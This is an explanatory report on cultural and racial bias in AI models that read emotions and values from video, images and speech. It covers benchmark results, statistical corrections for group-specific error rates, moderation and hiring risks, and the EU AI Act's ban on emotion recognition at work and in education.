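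The faces made a smaller difference, but recording quality can't explain it, because the recordings were the same for every face. For Indian-accented speech with background noise, Gemini made 2.7 more errors per 100 words when the face was an Asian man's than when it was a white man's. Two or three extra errors will rarely change the mood of a scene, but one might fall on the word a joke depends on.

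Labels affect both training and testing. A model trained on labels from one group learns that group's interpretations, including its stereotypes, and applies them to everyone. In a test, inconsistent labels for one culture will lower every model's score on that culture, even if the fault is not in the models.

### Emotion in seven languages

Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Tears or Cheers?*, built the CEDAR test from situations that people in different cultures react to differently. It has 10,962 items in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. For each language, 1,166 items consist of text alone and 400 add a still image. The model chooses which of 14 emotions the person in the situation feels. In one item, relatives greet each other with kisses on the cheek after months apart. Arabic, Hindi and Swahili speakers most often chose happiness, while Chinese and Japanese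 speakers chose embarrassment.

To find such situations, Dai and colleagues had three models predict the emotion in each language and kept only those where the predictions differed between languages. Native speakers then supplied the correct labels. Because of this filter, CEDAR does not measure how often a model misreads an ordinary scene. The filter also removed situations where cultures differ but the models predicted the same emotion in every language, which may be the clearest failures.

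Dai and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, with 41.1% on the items with images and 47.3% on the text items. The table shows its scores on the items with images beside those a model would get by always answering "contentment", the most common label in every language.

| Language | Always "contentment" | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
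| English | 31.50 | 50.28 | 18.78 |
| Hindi | 26.75 | 47.73 | 20.98 |
| Arabic | 29.75 | 45.75 | 16.00 |
| Spanish | 32.00 | 44.05 | 12.05 |
| Swahili | 22.00 | 42.60 | 20.60 |
| Chinese | 26.75 | 29.32 | 2.57 |
| Japanese | 27.00 | 29.07 | 2.07 |

Gemini's raw score is nearly eight points lower in Swahili than in English. But the Swahili labels are harder to guess, and Gemini's lead over a baseline that always gives the same answer is slightly larger in Swahili. Its serious problem is with Chinese and Japanese, where it barely beats that baseline.

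Inconsistent labels don't seem to be the cause. For each language, Dai and colleagues had two more native speakers label a sample and compared their answers with the answer key. For the items with images, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for Chinese, 0.75 for Japanese and 0.76 for English.

### Errors that lean one way

CEDAR also measures the direction of errors. Dai and colleagues sort the 14 emotions into four categories, according to whether they are pleasant or unpleasant and whether they involve high or low arousal (how energised a person feels). For each category, they calculate

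lean = (predicted items − true items) / all items × 100%.

Suppose native speakers put 100 of 400 items in a category and the model puts 60 there. The lean is (60 − 100) / 400 = −10%, so the model underuses the category by a tenth of the test items. Lean does not measure whether individual answers are right, and a model could have a lean of zero while getting every item wrong. It is most useful to people who want totals, such as the share of a country's videos that express a given mood.

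A model's tendency to choose an emotion more or less often than native speakers do counts as cultural bias only if it differs between cultures. On the items with images, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose amusement three times as often as native speakers did across all the languages, which could be a general tendency. The Japanese text items provide better evidence of a cultural difference. On those items, the models' rates of choosing unpleasant, low-arousal emotions clustered around 20 percentage points below the rate for Japanese speakers, a pattern that appeared in no other language. Japanese speakers chose embarrassment or sadness, the two emotions in that category, for 396 of the 1,166 items. A model with a rate 20 points lower would choose them for only about 163, so a researcher using it to count embarrassed or sad reactions would find fewer than half of them.

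### Why a Japanese prompt may not help with Japanese viewers

On the Japanese items with images, which ask about Japanese reactions, Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, scored 30.46% when prompted in Japanese and 44.14% when prompted in English. The second score is close to its 48.37% on the English items. The model had evidently learned much more about Japanese reactions than it could use with a Japanese prompt.

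Prompting a model in a particular language does not necessarily make it predict the reactions of people who speak that language. Much of what a model has learned about Japan may come from English text. With a Japanese prompt, the model also has to follow instructions and distinguish 14 emotion words in a language that probably makes up much less of its training data than English does.

Dai and colleagues suggest another explanation, that matching the languages strengthens stereotypes tied to that language. Gemma scored 39.30% on the same items with an Arabic prompt, which fits their explanation because Arabic and Japanese don't match. But the score would also fit a simpler explanation, such as an ambiguous emotion word in the Japanese prompt. Testing several Japanese wordings would help separate these explanations.

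Other tests also found an advantage for English, though not for every culture. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a text-only survey about expressing emotions. When answering as Latin Americans, all six models matched the human results better in English than in Spanish. Chen and colleagues tested the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B on *ArtECulture*, where the task is to predict which emotion a still artwork evokes in each group of viewers. They tried every combination of prompt language and audience. The scores are percentages.

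| Audience | English prompt | Chinese prompt | Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| English viewers | 57.58 | 49.04 | 48.46 |
| Chinese viewers | 49.63 | 38.73 | 36.38 |
| Arabic viewers | 37.85 | 30.04 | 38.00 |

When prompted in each audience's own language, the model scores about 19 points lower for Chinese viewers than for English ones. With English prompts for both, the gap shrinks to 8 points, so more than half of it came from the prompt language. The gap for Arabic viewers is about 20 points either way. Someone who uses a model for several audiences should test each combination of audience and prompt language, and name the audience in every prompt.

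### How much of the gap is bias

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, including some of the leading closed models of the first half of 2026, on *ArtECulture*. All 16 scored highest for English viewers, and 15 scored lowest for Arabic viewers.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.20 | 50.81 | 39.62 | 49.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.20 | 51.33 | 33.04 | 47.86 |
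| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.26 | 54.34 | 30.34 | 46.98 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.58 | 38.73 | 38.00 | 44.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.62 | 41.83 | 31.96 | 44.13 |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than the small, open-weight InternVL3.5-8B for English viewers but lower overall. Models made in China did not always score well for Chinese viewers. InternVL3.5-8B had the highest score of all 16 models for this group, but Qwen3.6-27B had one of the lower ones.

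Part of GPT-5.5's 27-point gap between English and Arabic viewers could come from differences in how often each emotion is the right answer for each group, rather than from bias. If contentment were the right answer for half of the pictures among English viewers and a quarter among Arabic viewers, a model that always answered "contentment" would show a gap of 25 points. Chen and colleagues do not report such a baseline alongside their scores. Anyone who repeats the test should calculate it for each culture before treating the whole gap as bias.

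The training experiment gives a rough idea of how much label difficulty affects the scores. After training on similar numbers of annotations from each group, Qwen3.6-27B scored 67.16% on new pictures for English viewers, 76.88% for Chinese and 61.56% for Arabic. Chinese labels were the easiest to predict after this training, so difficult labels don't explain the model's low original score for Chinese viewers. The gap between English and Arabic viewers fell from about 20 points to about 6. The remaining gap could mean that Arabic labels are harder to predict, or that the model had seen less about Arabic speakers before this training.

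### What the tests on video add

*VideoVista-CulturalLingo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models with 3,134 multiple-choice questions about real videos, including 231 about Chinese culture and 200 each about American and European culture. The culture questions cover facts, such as the name of a dish, rather than mood or emotion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four models from 2024 and early 2025.

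| Model | Chinese | American | European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8 | 67.8 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 45.5 | 55.8 | 59.2 |

The paper concludes that models do worse on Chinese culture than on Western culture. That holds for GPT-4o, but Gemini's and Qwen's scores on Chinese and American culture differ by only two or three points. With this many questions, a difference of less than about nine points could easily be chance. Both models also score much lower on American culture than on European culture. Their training data probably doesn't contain less about the United States than about Europe, so the American questions are probably harder, and the Chinese ones may be too.

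Individual errors can reveal biases that a country's overall score would hide, such as a preference for its more famous regions. When a video showed food from the Chinese province of Jiangxi, most models chose a famous dish from neighbouring Hunan, whose cooking is better known.

Most of the models also did worse on questions in Chinese than on those in English. But these were different questions, often about different videos, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of language from that of content. CEDAR and *ArtECulture* provide better evidence on the effect of language because they vary the prompt language for the same items.

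### High scores that don't need the picture

A high score across many cultures can also be misleading. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open-weight models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. The test had 5,095 multiple-choice questions about 394 still images of rituals, gatherings and other social scenes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 93.9% right, compared with about 98% for people.

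On one of the three sets of pictures, the model scored 95.7% with the images and 94.6% without them, so the images made little difference. The annotators had removed questions that showed people in an undignified light. As a result, the right answer was usually kind or respectful and the wrong answers were often negative, so a model could do well by choosing the nicest option.

The regional results have the same weakness. InternVL3.5-8B scored about 70% to 75% on pictures from Argentina and Russia, while several models scored above 95% on those from Colombia and France. Al Nazi and colleagues consider this strong evidence that models do not reason equally well about all cultures. But the comparison uses only 83 pictures from at least nine countries, which is at most about nine pictures per country on average. And if most questions can be answered without the picture, a low score for Argentina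 may reflect the wording of a few questions more than the model's knowledge of the country.

A better test would include scenes where the kindest interpretation is wrong. For instance, a polite smile might hide offence, and the model would need both the visual evidence and knowledge of the local custom to recognise that the person is offended.

### When the person shown changes the answer

*Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2025) looked for stereotypes by keeping the event the same and changing the person. It gave four open-weight models 2,100 written descriptions of emotional events, such as a former friend spreading rumours, and asked what a given person would mainly feel. Each prompt identified the person with words such as "Black male", a photograph, or both. The 400 photographs showed equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latin and white people with neutral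 expressions, so the faces gave no evidence of emotion.

Given only text, the models attributed anger to Black people 39% more often than to Asian people for the same events (about 34,300 times versus about 24,600). They attributed shame most often to Asian people. They also tended to attribute sadness and fear to women, and anger and frustration to men. In photographs of Black people, they attributed anger most often to those with the darkest skin.

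The differences between racial groups were smallest when the models saw only a photograph. The models identified a person's group with an average accuracy of 77%, compared with 25% for guessing. Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that the models recognised race but mostly did not use it unless a word drew attention to it.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) similarly found that four open-weight models were far more likely to call the same remark "very offensive" when the text attributed it to a Black person.

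*Bias and Fairness on Multimodal Emotion Detection Algorithms* (Schmitz, Ahmed and Cao, 2022), an older comparison of emotion recognition systems, found the least bias when a system used text alone. This is compatible with the newer results, because a transcript does not normally state the speaker's race. A written description of a video might, and some systems first turn a video into a script and then label the script. If a script includes "a Black woman raises her voice", it adds the kind of wording that produced the largest differences. Developers could tell the model that writes the script to leave out race unless it matters to the content, then check whether the labels change.

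These experiments do not show how often race would change a model's reading of a real video. A video usually contains a moving face, a voice and a situation, and strong evidence of joy could outweigh a stereotype. The risk is probably greatest for ambiguous expressions, such as a frown that could mean anger or concentration. Researchers could test this with videos like those of Nachesa and colleagues, which pair different faces with the same speech.

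CEDAR rewards a model for changing its answer between groups, while *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* treats such a change as bias. But CEDAR has answers from native speakers in each group, and its prompts concern a cultural setting. A face is poor evidence of culture, since a Black man in a video might have grown up in Lagos, London or São Paulo.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

Chen and colleagues tried to improve models' answers by giving them facts about each audience. They built a collection of 8,439 entries from the training part of *ArtECulture* in four steps:

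1. Gemini 3.5 Flash lists the things in each picture that might carry cultural meaning, such as a full moon or a crane.
2. For each thing and each culture, software calculates how often pictures containing it evoked each emotion. If 20 pictures contain a full moon and Chinese viewers' majority label was sadness for 9, contentment for 7 and awe for 4, the share for sadness is 9 / 20 = 45%. Sadness becomes the main emotion for "full moon" in Chinese culture.
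3. Gemini writes reasons for the association.
4. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each read only the reasons and guess the emotion. If either guesses wrong, native speakers review the entry.

During testing, the model first lists what it sees in a new picture. The system then finds the matching entries for the chosen audience and adds them to the prompt. This method, called retrieval, needs no training and works with closed models. It raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's overall score from 49.88% to 56.55%. Most of the gain was for Chinese viewers (from 50.81% to 65.24%), with smaller gains for Arabic viewers (from 39.62% to 43.89%) and English viewers (from 59.20% to 60.53%).

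Experiments with Qwen3.6-27B help to explain why retrieval works. The table also includes fine-tuning, meaning further training on the *ArtECulture* examples.

| Help given to Qwen3.6-27B | English | Chinese | Arabic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.58 | 38.73 | 38.00 | 44.77 |
| Told to reason from its own knowledge | 55.67 | 47.57 | 33.28 | 45.51 |
| Random entries | 57.58 | 55.08 | 35.49 | 49.39 |
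| Entries for the wrong culture | 54.93 | 53.61 | 41.68 | 50.07 |
| Entries for the right culture | 58.76 | 63.92 | 44.18 | 55.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 67.16 | 76.88 | 61.56 | 68.53 |

For Chinese viewers, random entries alone produced 16 of the 25 points gained by retrieval. These entries had nothing to do with the picture but gave the model an idea of which emotions were common in the test. Much of the model's original error for Chinese viewers therefore probably came from favouring the wrong labels, which a short list of how often each emotion typically occurs might have corrected more simply. Knowledge of the right culture still mattered, since the matching entries beat those for the wrong culture by 5.55 points overall.

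Fine-tuning raised accuracy far more, but it weakened the explanations. In the open-weight models, their average length fell from 30.5 words to 15.1, and many became generic. The fine-tuned model justified one answer by citing how detailed the rocks and trees were. Native speakers compared its explanations with the original model's and preferred the original's in 59% of English comparisons, 76% of Chinese and 68% of Arabic. Chen and colleagues think this happened because each picture had several human explanations and the model learned to write short text that would suit any of them. A developer could use the fine-tuned model for labels and another model for explanations, but those explanations would no longer describe how the system reached its answer.

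Both methods learned from the same collection that supplied the test pictures. As a check, Chen and colleagues tried them on CEDAR's items with images in English, Chinese and Arabic. Retrieval raised Qwen3.6-27B's average from 28.66% to 32.33% but lowered its English score from 44.50% to 37.50%. Fine-tuning raised the average to 42.50% and improved all three languages. The Chinese score rose from 13.75% to 39.25%, but always answering "contentment" would have scored about twice the initial 13.75%. Some of the improvement in Chinese may come from learning to use emotion labels in that language rather than from learning about Chinese viewers.

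### Larger models and longer instructions

Using a larger model is a less reliable way to reduce cultural bias. On the American clips in VideoNorms, the 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 did slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter version. Size helped more on CEDAR's items with images, where the average rose from 31.88% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 40.01% for the 235-billion-parameter version. The gap between English and Swahili fell from 27 points to 17, but the gap between English and Japanese stayed at about 16 because scores in both languages rose by similar amounts.

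A smaller gap between groups isn't always an improvement. Dai and colleagues praise the Aya models, which Cohere built for many languages, for scores that vary little between languages. Aya-Vision-8B is fairly consistent on the items with images partly because it never scores above 43%. Gemini 2.5 Flash varies more, but it beats Aya-Vision-8B by about 13 to 15 points in Arabic, Spanish and Hindi. Gemini would serve an Arabic-speaking user better, so a report on fairness should give each group's score along with the gap.

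Instructions do little if the model lacks the knowledge they require. In the *ViMU* tests of implied meaning, adding definitions of the categories barely changed the models' pattern of errors. Telling Qwen3.6-27B to reason from its own cultural knowledge improved its answers for Chinese viewers but worsened them for Arabic viewers. Reasoning from mistaken beliefs about a group can make a wrong answer more likely.

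### Replacing one default with another

If a model assumes that everyone reacts like an English speaker, telling it that the viewers are Chinese may only make it assume that all Chinese viewers react the same way. The retrieval system could lead to this mistake. In the full-moon example, the entry records sadness as the main emotion, although 11 of the 20 pictures evoked something else. A model given that entry might label a cheerful family picnic under a full moon as sad.

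In their survey, Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared the six models with 598 people who had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. Latin Americans said they would express emotions that bring people together, such as friendliness and guilt, more strongly than emotions that assert the self, such as pride and anger. European Americans did the reverse. When answering as people from the United States, Mexico and Chile, all six models gave higher ratings to the emotions that bring people together for every group. The models were therefore wrong about European Americans, even though their training data probably contains a great deal about this group.

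The models also gave nearly the same rating each time, while people's ratings varied widely. Increasing the randomness of the models' answers made little difference. The survey used only text and asked models to play a person rather than interpret a video. But a system told to "answer as a Mexican viewer" could have the same problem, in which case 100 such answers would provide little more information than one.

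A model that correctly identifies a country's most common reaction will still be wrong about many individuals. In *ArtECulture*, about one Chinese vote in four differed from the picture's most common emotion. A safer system would report the range of reactions, for example that about half of Chinese viewers are likely to feel sad and a third content. Developers could build this from the same data by keeping all the shares from step 2 instead of only the largest. They could then test the model on new viewers of different ages, regions and religions to check whether it predicts the minority reactions as well as the most common one.

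## Deciding whether to use a model's readings

Whether a model's readings are good enough depends on how much harm a mistake does and to whom. In a study of trends, one wrong label barely changes the total, and the total does harm only if it misleads somebody. In moderation, a false alarm can get a harmless video taken down, while a miss leaves an attack online, so the two errors hurt different people. In hiring or education, one misreading can lose someone a job or a place, and that person will rarely find out what the model concluded.

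### What a model makes possible

The best argument for using a model is that it can code more videos than people could. Ancis and colleagues say that coding videos by hand is reliable but so costly that studies stay small. One hand-coded study they cite covered 100 trending videos under a COVID-19 vaccine hashtag, while they covered 7,311 TikTok videos with their own method. They can also add a question by writing it into the prompt, without collecting new training data.

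The annotators of DrivelHub+ explained about five clips an hour. At that speed, one person would need about 32,600 hours, or 18 years of full-time work, to explain each of Zha and Chang's 162,965 TikTok posts once. Yes-or-no labels are quicker, but at 30 an hour they would still take three years.

A model is also more consistent than a team of human coders, who get tired and leave, but it repeats its mistakes. When ten coders have different blind spots, their errors partly cancel out, whereas a model that misses a custom once will probably miss it in thousands of videos. If it misses more in one culture than in another, the study will report a cultural difference that does not exist.

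### A false cultural difference

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 videos from each of two groups, and 30% of the videos in each group express the value of tradition. A model detects 90% of these videos in group A but only 60% in group B, perhaps because it doesn't recognise group B's ceremonies. In both groups, it also wrongly flags 10% of the videos that don't express tradition.

| | Group A | Group B |
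|---|---|---|
| Videos that express the value | 300 | 300 |
| True cases detected | 270 | 180 |
| Other videos wrongly flagged | 70 | 70 |
| Total reported | 340 (34%) | 250 (25%) |

The researcher would wrongly conclude that group A cares more about tradition. A significance test would not catch the mistake, because chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 100,000 tries. More videos would make the false result look even more certain.

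If the researcher knows the model's error rates, simple algebra recovers the truth. With s as the detection rate, f as the false-alarm rate and π as the true share, the reported share is

r = sπ + f(1 − π), so π = (r − f) / (s − f).

This gives (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30 for group A and (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.30 for group B. The researcher has to measure the error rates separately for each group. If the researcher uses the average detection rate of 75% for both, the estimates become 37% and 23%, and the false gap grows from 9 points to 14.

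The researcher can estimate the error rates by having local viewers label a random sample of each group's videos, but a small sample gives poor estimates. Of 100 labelled videos from group B, only about 30 would be true cases, so the measured detection rate could easily fall anywhere between 42% and 78%. Correcting the model's count with these estimates leaves a margin of error of about 14 points on group B's share. The researcher would do better to ignore the model and count the human labels, which have a margin of 9 points.

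A different calculation makes better use of the same labels. In group B, 72% of the flagged videos and 16% of the unflagged ones really express the value. The researcher can estimate those two shares from the sample and weight them by how many videos the model flagged in the whole collection:

0.25 × 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.30.

The table gives the approximate 95% margins for group B, in percentage points, when the collection is large.

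| Videos labelled | Human labels alone | Correction by error rates | Weighting flagged and unflagged videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 | ±14.4 | ±7.6 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | ±4.6 | ±2.4 |

With weighting, 100 human labels plus the model's readings give the same precision as about 250 human labels alone in group A, but only about 140 in group B, where the model's readings are less accurate. If a researcher needs only a single overall percentage, hiring a few more viewers might be simpler. The model is more useful for finding particular videos, or for comparing hundreds of creators and months, too many for a hand-labelled sample to cover.

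Correcting for error rates is still useful when the labels come from a different but similar collection, such as last year's videos. If videos expressing tradition have become more common since then, the share of flags that are right will have changed, but the detection rate may not have. The correction becomes unreliable when the model's detection rate is barely higher than its false-alarm rate. If those rates are 20% and 10%, the formula divides by 0.10, which multiplies any error in the reported share by ten.

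A correction formula can't resolve a disagreement between experts about the labels. In Ancis and colleagues' study, for example, one expert called 9% of the videos educational and the other called 22% of them that, so the model's corrected total would match whichever expert's labels the researcher used. The researcher should report both figures, because averaging them would hide the disagreement.

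Disputed labels are a bigger problem when comparing cultures. If a strict panel labels group A and a lenient one labels group B, the correction will reproduce the difference between the panels. To check whether the panels use the same standard, a few people who know both cultures well could label some videos from each group.

### Flagging videos for moderators

Ancis and colleagues review research showing that hate speech is a fairly small share of what people post, which makes even a good model's flags unreliable. If 1% of 100,000 videos are hateful and the model has group A's error rates, it will flag 900 hateful videos and 9,900 harmless ones. Automatic removal would take down 11 harmless videos for every hateful one. The same model is much more useful as a filter for human reviewers, who would watch 10,800 videos instead of 100,000 and still see 90% of the hateful ones. With group B's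 detection rate, they would see only 60%, and 400 hateful videos would stay up.

Some of the harmless videos that a model flags may be attempts to fight hatred. People who answer hate speech may have to repeat it to mock it or expose its contradictions. One campaigner against antisemitism studied by Ancis and colleagues uses humour in 99% of videos. A model that recognises a hateful slogan but not the mockery would flag the reply along with the original. Gemini 1.5 Pro was worse at recognising values that a TikTok video opposes than values the video endorses.

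Removing such replies is unfair to the people who made them and may also discourage bystanders from speaking up. In research that Ancis and colleagues cite, bystanders who saw other users challenge hate speech were more likely to speak up than those who saw only neutral replies. Hashtags are also an unreliable guide to which side a user is on, because right-wing accounts tried to take over #StopAsianHate.

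These errors would probably be more common for some cultures than others, as they were when models judged norms in American and Chinese television clips, but no such test can predict error rates on a platform. DrivelHub+ is one of the better tests of implied meaning, but Wang and colleagues removed harassment and hate speech from it, and most of its clips are in English. A high score on it would be weak evidence that a model can recognize coded abuse in Tagalog or Hausa.

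A platform therefore has to measure its own errors in each language, and the misses are hard to find. In the group B example, the 400 missed videos are among 89,500 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged videos would contain only four or five misses. User reports would turn up more, but mainly in communities that trust the platform enough to complain. If moderators check only what the model flags, they will underestimate harmful content most in the languages where the model misses the most.

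### Scoring a person

Companies already use software to score recorded job interviews. Allison Koenecke of Cornell Tech told Axios that many Fortune 100 companies use HireVue's software, which transcribes applicants' answers and scores them (*AI can't hear everyone equally*, 2025). The scores can help decide who gets another interview. She worries that using one speech model for everybody looks fair but produces different outcomes if the model is biased. HireVue replied that it evaluates candidates only on job-related matters.

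A speaker's accent can change how a model responds. *VIBE* (2026) tests this in models that take recorded speech without pictures, and repeats the test on a second collection, in which 24 speakers with various first languages read a wide range of sentences. The models ranked similarly for bias on both collections, with a rank correlation of 0.76, so the result does not depend on one set of recordings. Accent made the most difference on the advisory task, with an average bias score of 8.25, and the least on reviewing job candidates, with an average of 1.97.

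The low figure for candidates is somewhat reassuring, but it is an average. One model, DeSTA, was the most biased on four of the five tasks, so an employer needs the result for the system it plans to buy.

A speaker's face can change what a model reports about the voice. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that paired the same recordings of native speakers with different faces. In English-language settings, most of the closed models reported a foreign accent when the face shown was Asian, although the audio was standard native speech. In Korean settings, the same models rated speakers as more competent than the baseline whatever face was shown, with the largest increases for white and Black faces. A model could therefore pass a fairness test in Korean but fail one in English.

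An employer who wants to judge what candidates say can avoid this bias by withholding the picture. Scoring only a transcript would leave another bias, because Gemini 2.5 Flash made more transcription errors with Indian accents than with American ones.

Small biases matter in hiring because employers select from the top. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the employer interviews everyone above a cutoff that 10% of applicants reach. If the model takes three points off every applicant with a certain accent, only 5.7% of that group will reach the cutoff. The group loses more than four in ten of the interviews it should have had, even though the shift would hardly show in the average scores.

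Human interviewers are biased too, but a model's bias is easier to test. An auditor can show a model the same answer with a different face thousands of times, whereas an interviewer would remember the earlier versions. This is an advantage if somebody runs the audit and the employer acts on it. However, an applicant whom a widely used model misjudges may meet the same error at every company that uses it, while an applicant whom one interviewer misjudges may do better with the next.

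Reading an applicant's emotions in an interview is harder to defend than scoring the answers. Psychologists dispute whether a face shows what a person feels, and nerves alone can make an applicant look unhappy. The formulas that corrected the total in the tradition example can't help here, because they adjust a count but don't identify the people the model misread.

### What European law bans

The European Union's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, an employer may not use AI to read job applicants' emotions from their faces or voices. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

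The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The reasons for the ban come from the Act, whose preamble refers to the limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability of emotion recognition. Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of the four standards that Barrett and colleagues proposed in their review, which the guidelines cite. The other reason for the ban is that workers and students have little power to refuse.

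The ban covers recruitment, admissions and online work as well as offices and classrooms, according to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum. It does not cover customers. A call centre may track its callers' emotions by voice without breaking the ban, but it must not track its own staff in the same way, according to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

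The exceptions are narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the medical exception for therapeutic uses requires a certified medical device and does not cover monitoring stress or burnout. The safety exception is for protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use it to prevent theft or fraud. The ban does not apply to detecting a driver's fatigue, because the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states rather than emotions.

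**Legal definition of emotion recognition.** The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data is personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of typing. The European Commission interprets the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education as covering only systems that use such data. In the Commission's examples, a broadcaster may use software to count how often its presenters smile at the camera, but software that concludes from a frown that an employee is unhappy is recognising emotion. Software that infers anger is also recognising emotion, even if it labels the result an "angry attitude". Software that judges the tone of a written article is outside the ban because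 it uses no biometric data.

By this definition, a model is not recognising anyone's emotion when it calls a film gloomy because of its music, colours and editing. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model that calls the film gloomy because the lead actor looks miserable, since the model processes a real person's face but the misery is a character's. The law's treatment of mood in general is also somewhat uncertain because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, the law does not distinguish moods from emotions. A manager who asks a model for "the mood of the meeting" from a recording should assume that the ban applies, because the model would have to infer that mood from employees' faces and voices.

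Converting a video to text first probably does not solve the problem. A transcript of the words looks like the written text that the Commission excludes, but a description such as "the woman on the left frowns and looks tense" is text that software produced by processing her face.

The European Commission and the Future of Privacy Forum also disagree about what counts as biometric data. The Commission's guidelines use the AI Act's definition, which is broader than the one in EU data protection law. The data protection definition covers only data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The Forum objects that, under the Act's preamble, its definition should be read in light of the narrower one. If a court agreed, the ban might not cover systems that detect emotion but cannot identify anyone.

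**Other duties in December 2026.** Emotion recognition that the Act permits still carries duties, but lawmakers have postponed the heaviest ones. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. It moved the requirements for high-risk systems in biometrics, employment and education from August 2026 to December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

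| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform | People exposed to permitted emotion recognition | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements | Other emotion recognition, and listed systems for employment and education | Apply from 2 December 2027 |

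Whoever uses the system must tell people about it by the time they are first exposed to it, except in some criminal investigations, under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page. The user must disclose that the system is operating but need not explain its purpose, and the duty also covers analysis of recordings, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

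A shop can easily inform people that it uses emotion recognition by putting a sign at the door, but informing them is much harder for a marketing firm that downloads 10,000 strangers' videos and analyzes their faces. The firm could study the words, music and editing instead of the faces, since these often convey the emotional tone.

Data protection law also applies, and regulators used it against emotion recognition before the AI Act existed. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection rules by using AI to analyse customers' and employees' emotions, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. A use that the AI Act does not ban, such as the call centre's, can therefore still be illegal.

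### Validating one particular use

Good scores on public tests are a reason to try a model, but the error rates that matter are those on the user's own videos. The procedure below uses the example of a broadcaster that wants to know whether its Arabic and English videos endorse tradition.

1. **Define the inference.** "Does this video endorse tradition, as viewers in Egypt would see it?" is a question that people can answer and a model can get wrong. "What are its values?" is too vague to score. The broadcaster should also decide now which error would be worse and how many it can accept, before a flattering result tempts it to lower the standard. If the question concerns what employees or students feel, the legal check comes first.

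2. **Recruit viewers from the relevant groups.** The intended audience should supply the labels, which may mean people in several countries, of different ages and religions. Three graduates from one city can label a great many videos without representing anyone else. A few viewers who know both cultures should label videos from each.

3. **Label a random sample.** The viewers should work separately and without seeing the model's answers. The broadcaster should keep every vote, so that it can later tell the model's mistakes from cases on which people disagree. If endorsements of tradition are rare, it can include extra flagged videos to find enough of them, then give those videos less weight when it estimates totals.

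4. **Compare the errors by group.** The detection rate and the false-alarm rate need separate figures for each group, with margins. With 30 true cases per group, detection rates of 90% and 60% would clearly differ. Rates of 90% and 75% might differ only by chance, yet if that gap were real and 30% of the videos endorsed tradition, it would create a false difference of 4.5 points. When the margins are too wide to rule out a gap that matters, the broadcaster needs more labels.

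5. **Set a threshold for human review.** A person should check a label when

   chance of error × cost of error > cost of review.

If a review costs €1 and a wrong decision costs €20, a person should check every label with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. In the moderation example, 11 of every 12 flags were wrong, so people would have to check them all. For a trend, a single wrong label does almost no harm, and the money is better spent on the random sample. When the decision concerns a person's job, an error does so much harm that somebody has to judge every case. The model then saves little work, and its label may sway the reviewer. The chance of error has to come from the labelled sample, because a model's confidence score of 80% may be accurate for English videos but much too high for Arabic ones.

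6. **Repeat after a model change.** Companies can change a hosted model without notice, so the broadcaster should keep its labelled sample private and rerun it on a schedule, as well as whenever the model, the prompt or the frame sampling changes.

An upgrade can create false trends even when average detection improves. Suppose a new model in the earlier example raises detection from 90% to 98% in group A but lowers it from 60% to 55% in group B, with the same false alarms. Average detection rises, but the reported share goes up from 34% to about 36% in group A and down from 25% to about 24% in group B. A chart of the results would show tradition becoming more common in one culture and less common in the other on the day of the upgrade, even though the kinds of videos people made had not changed.
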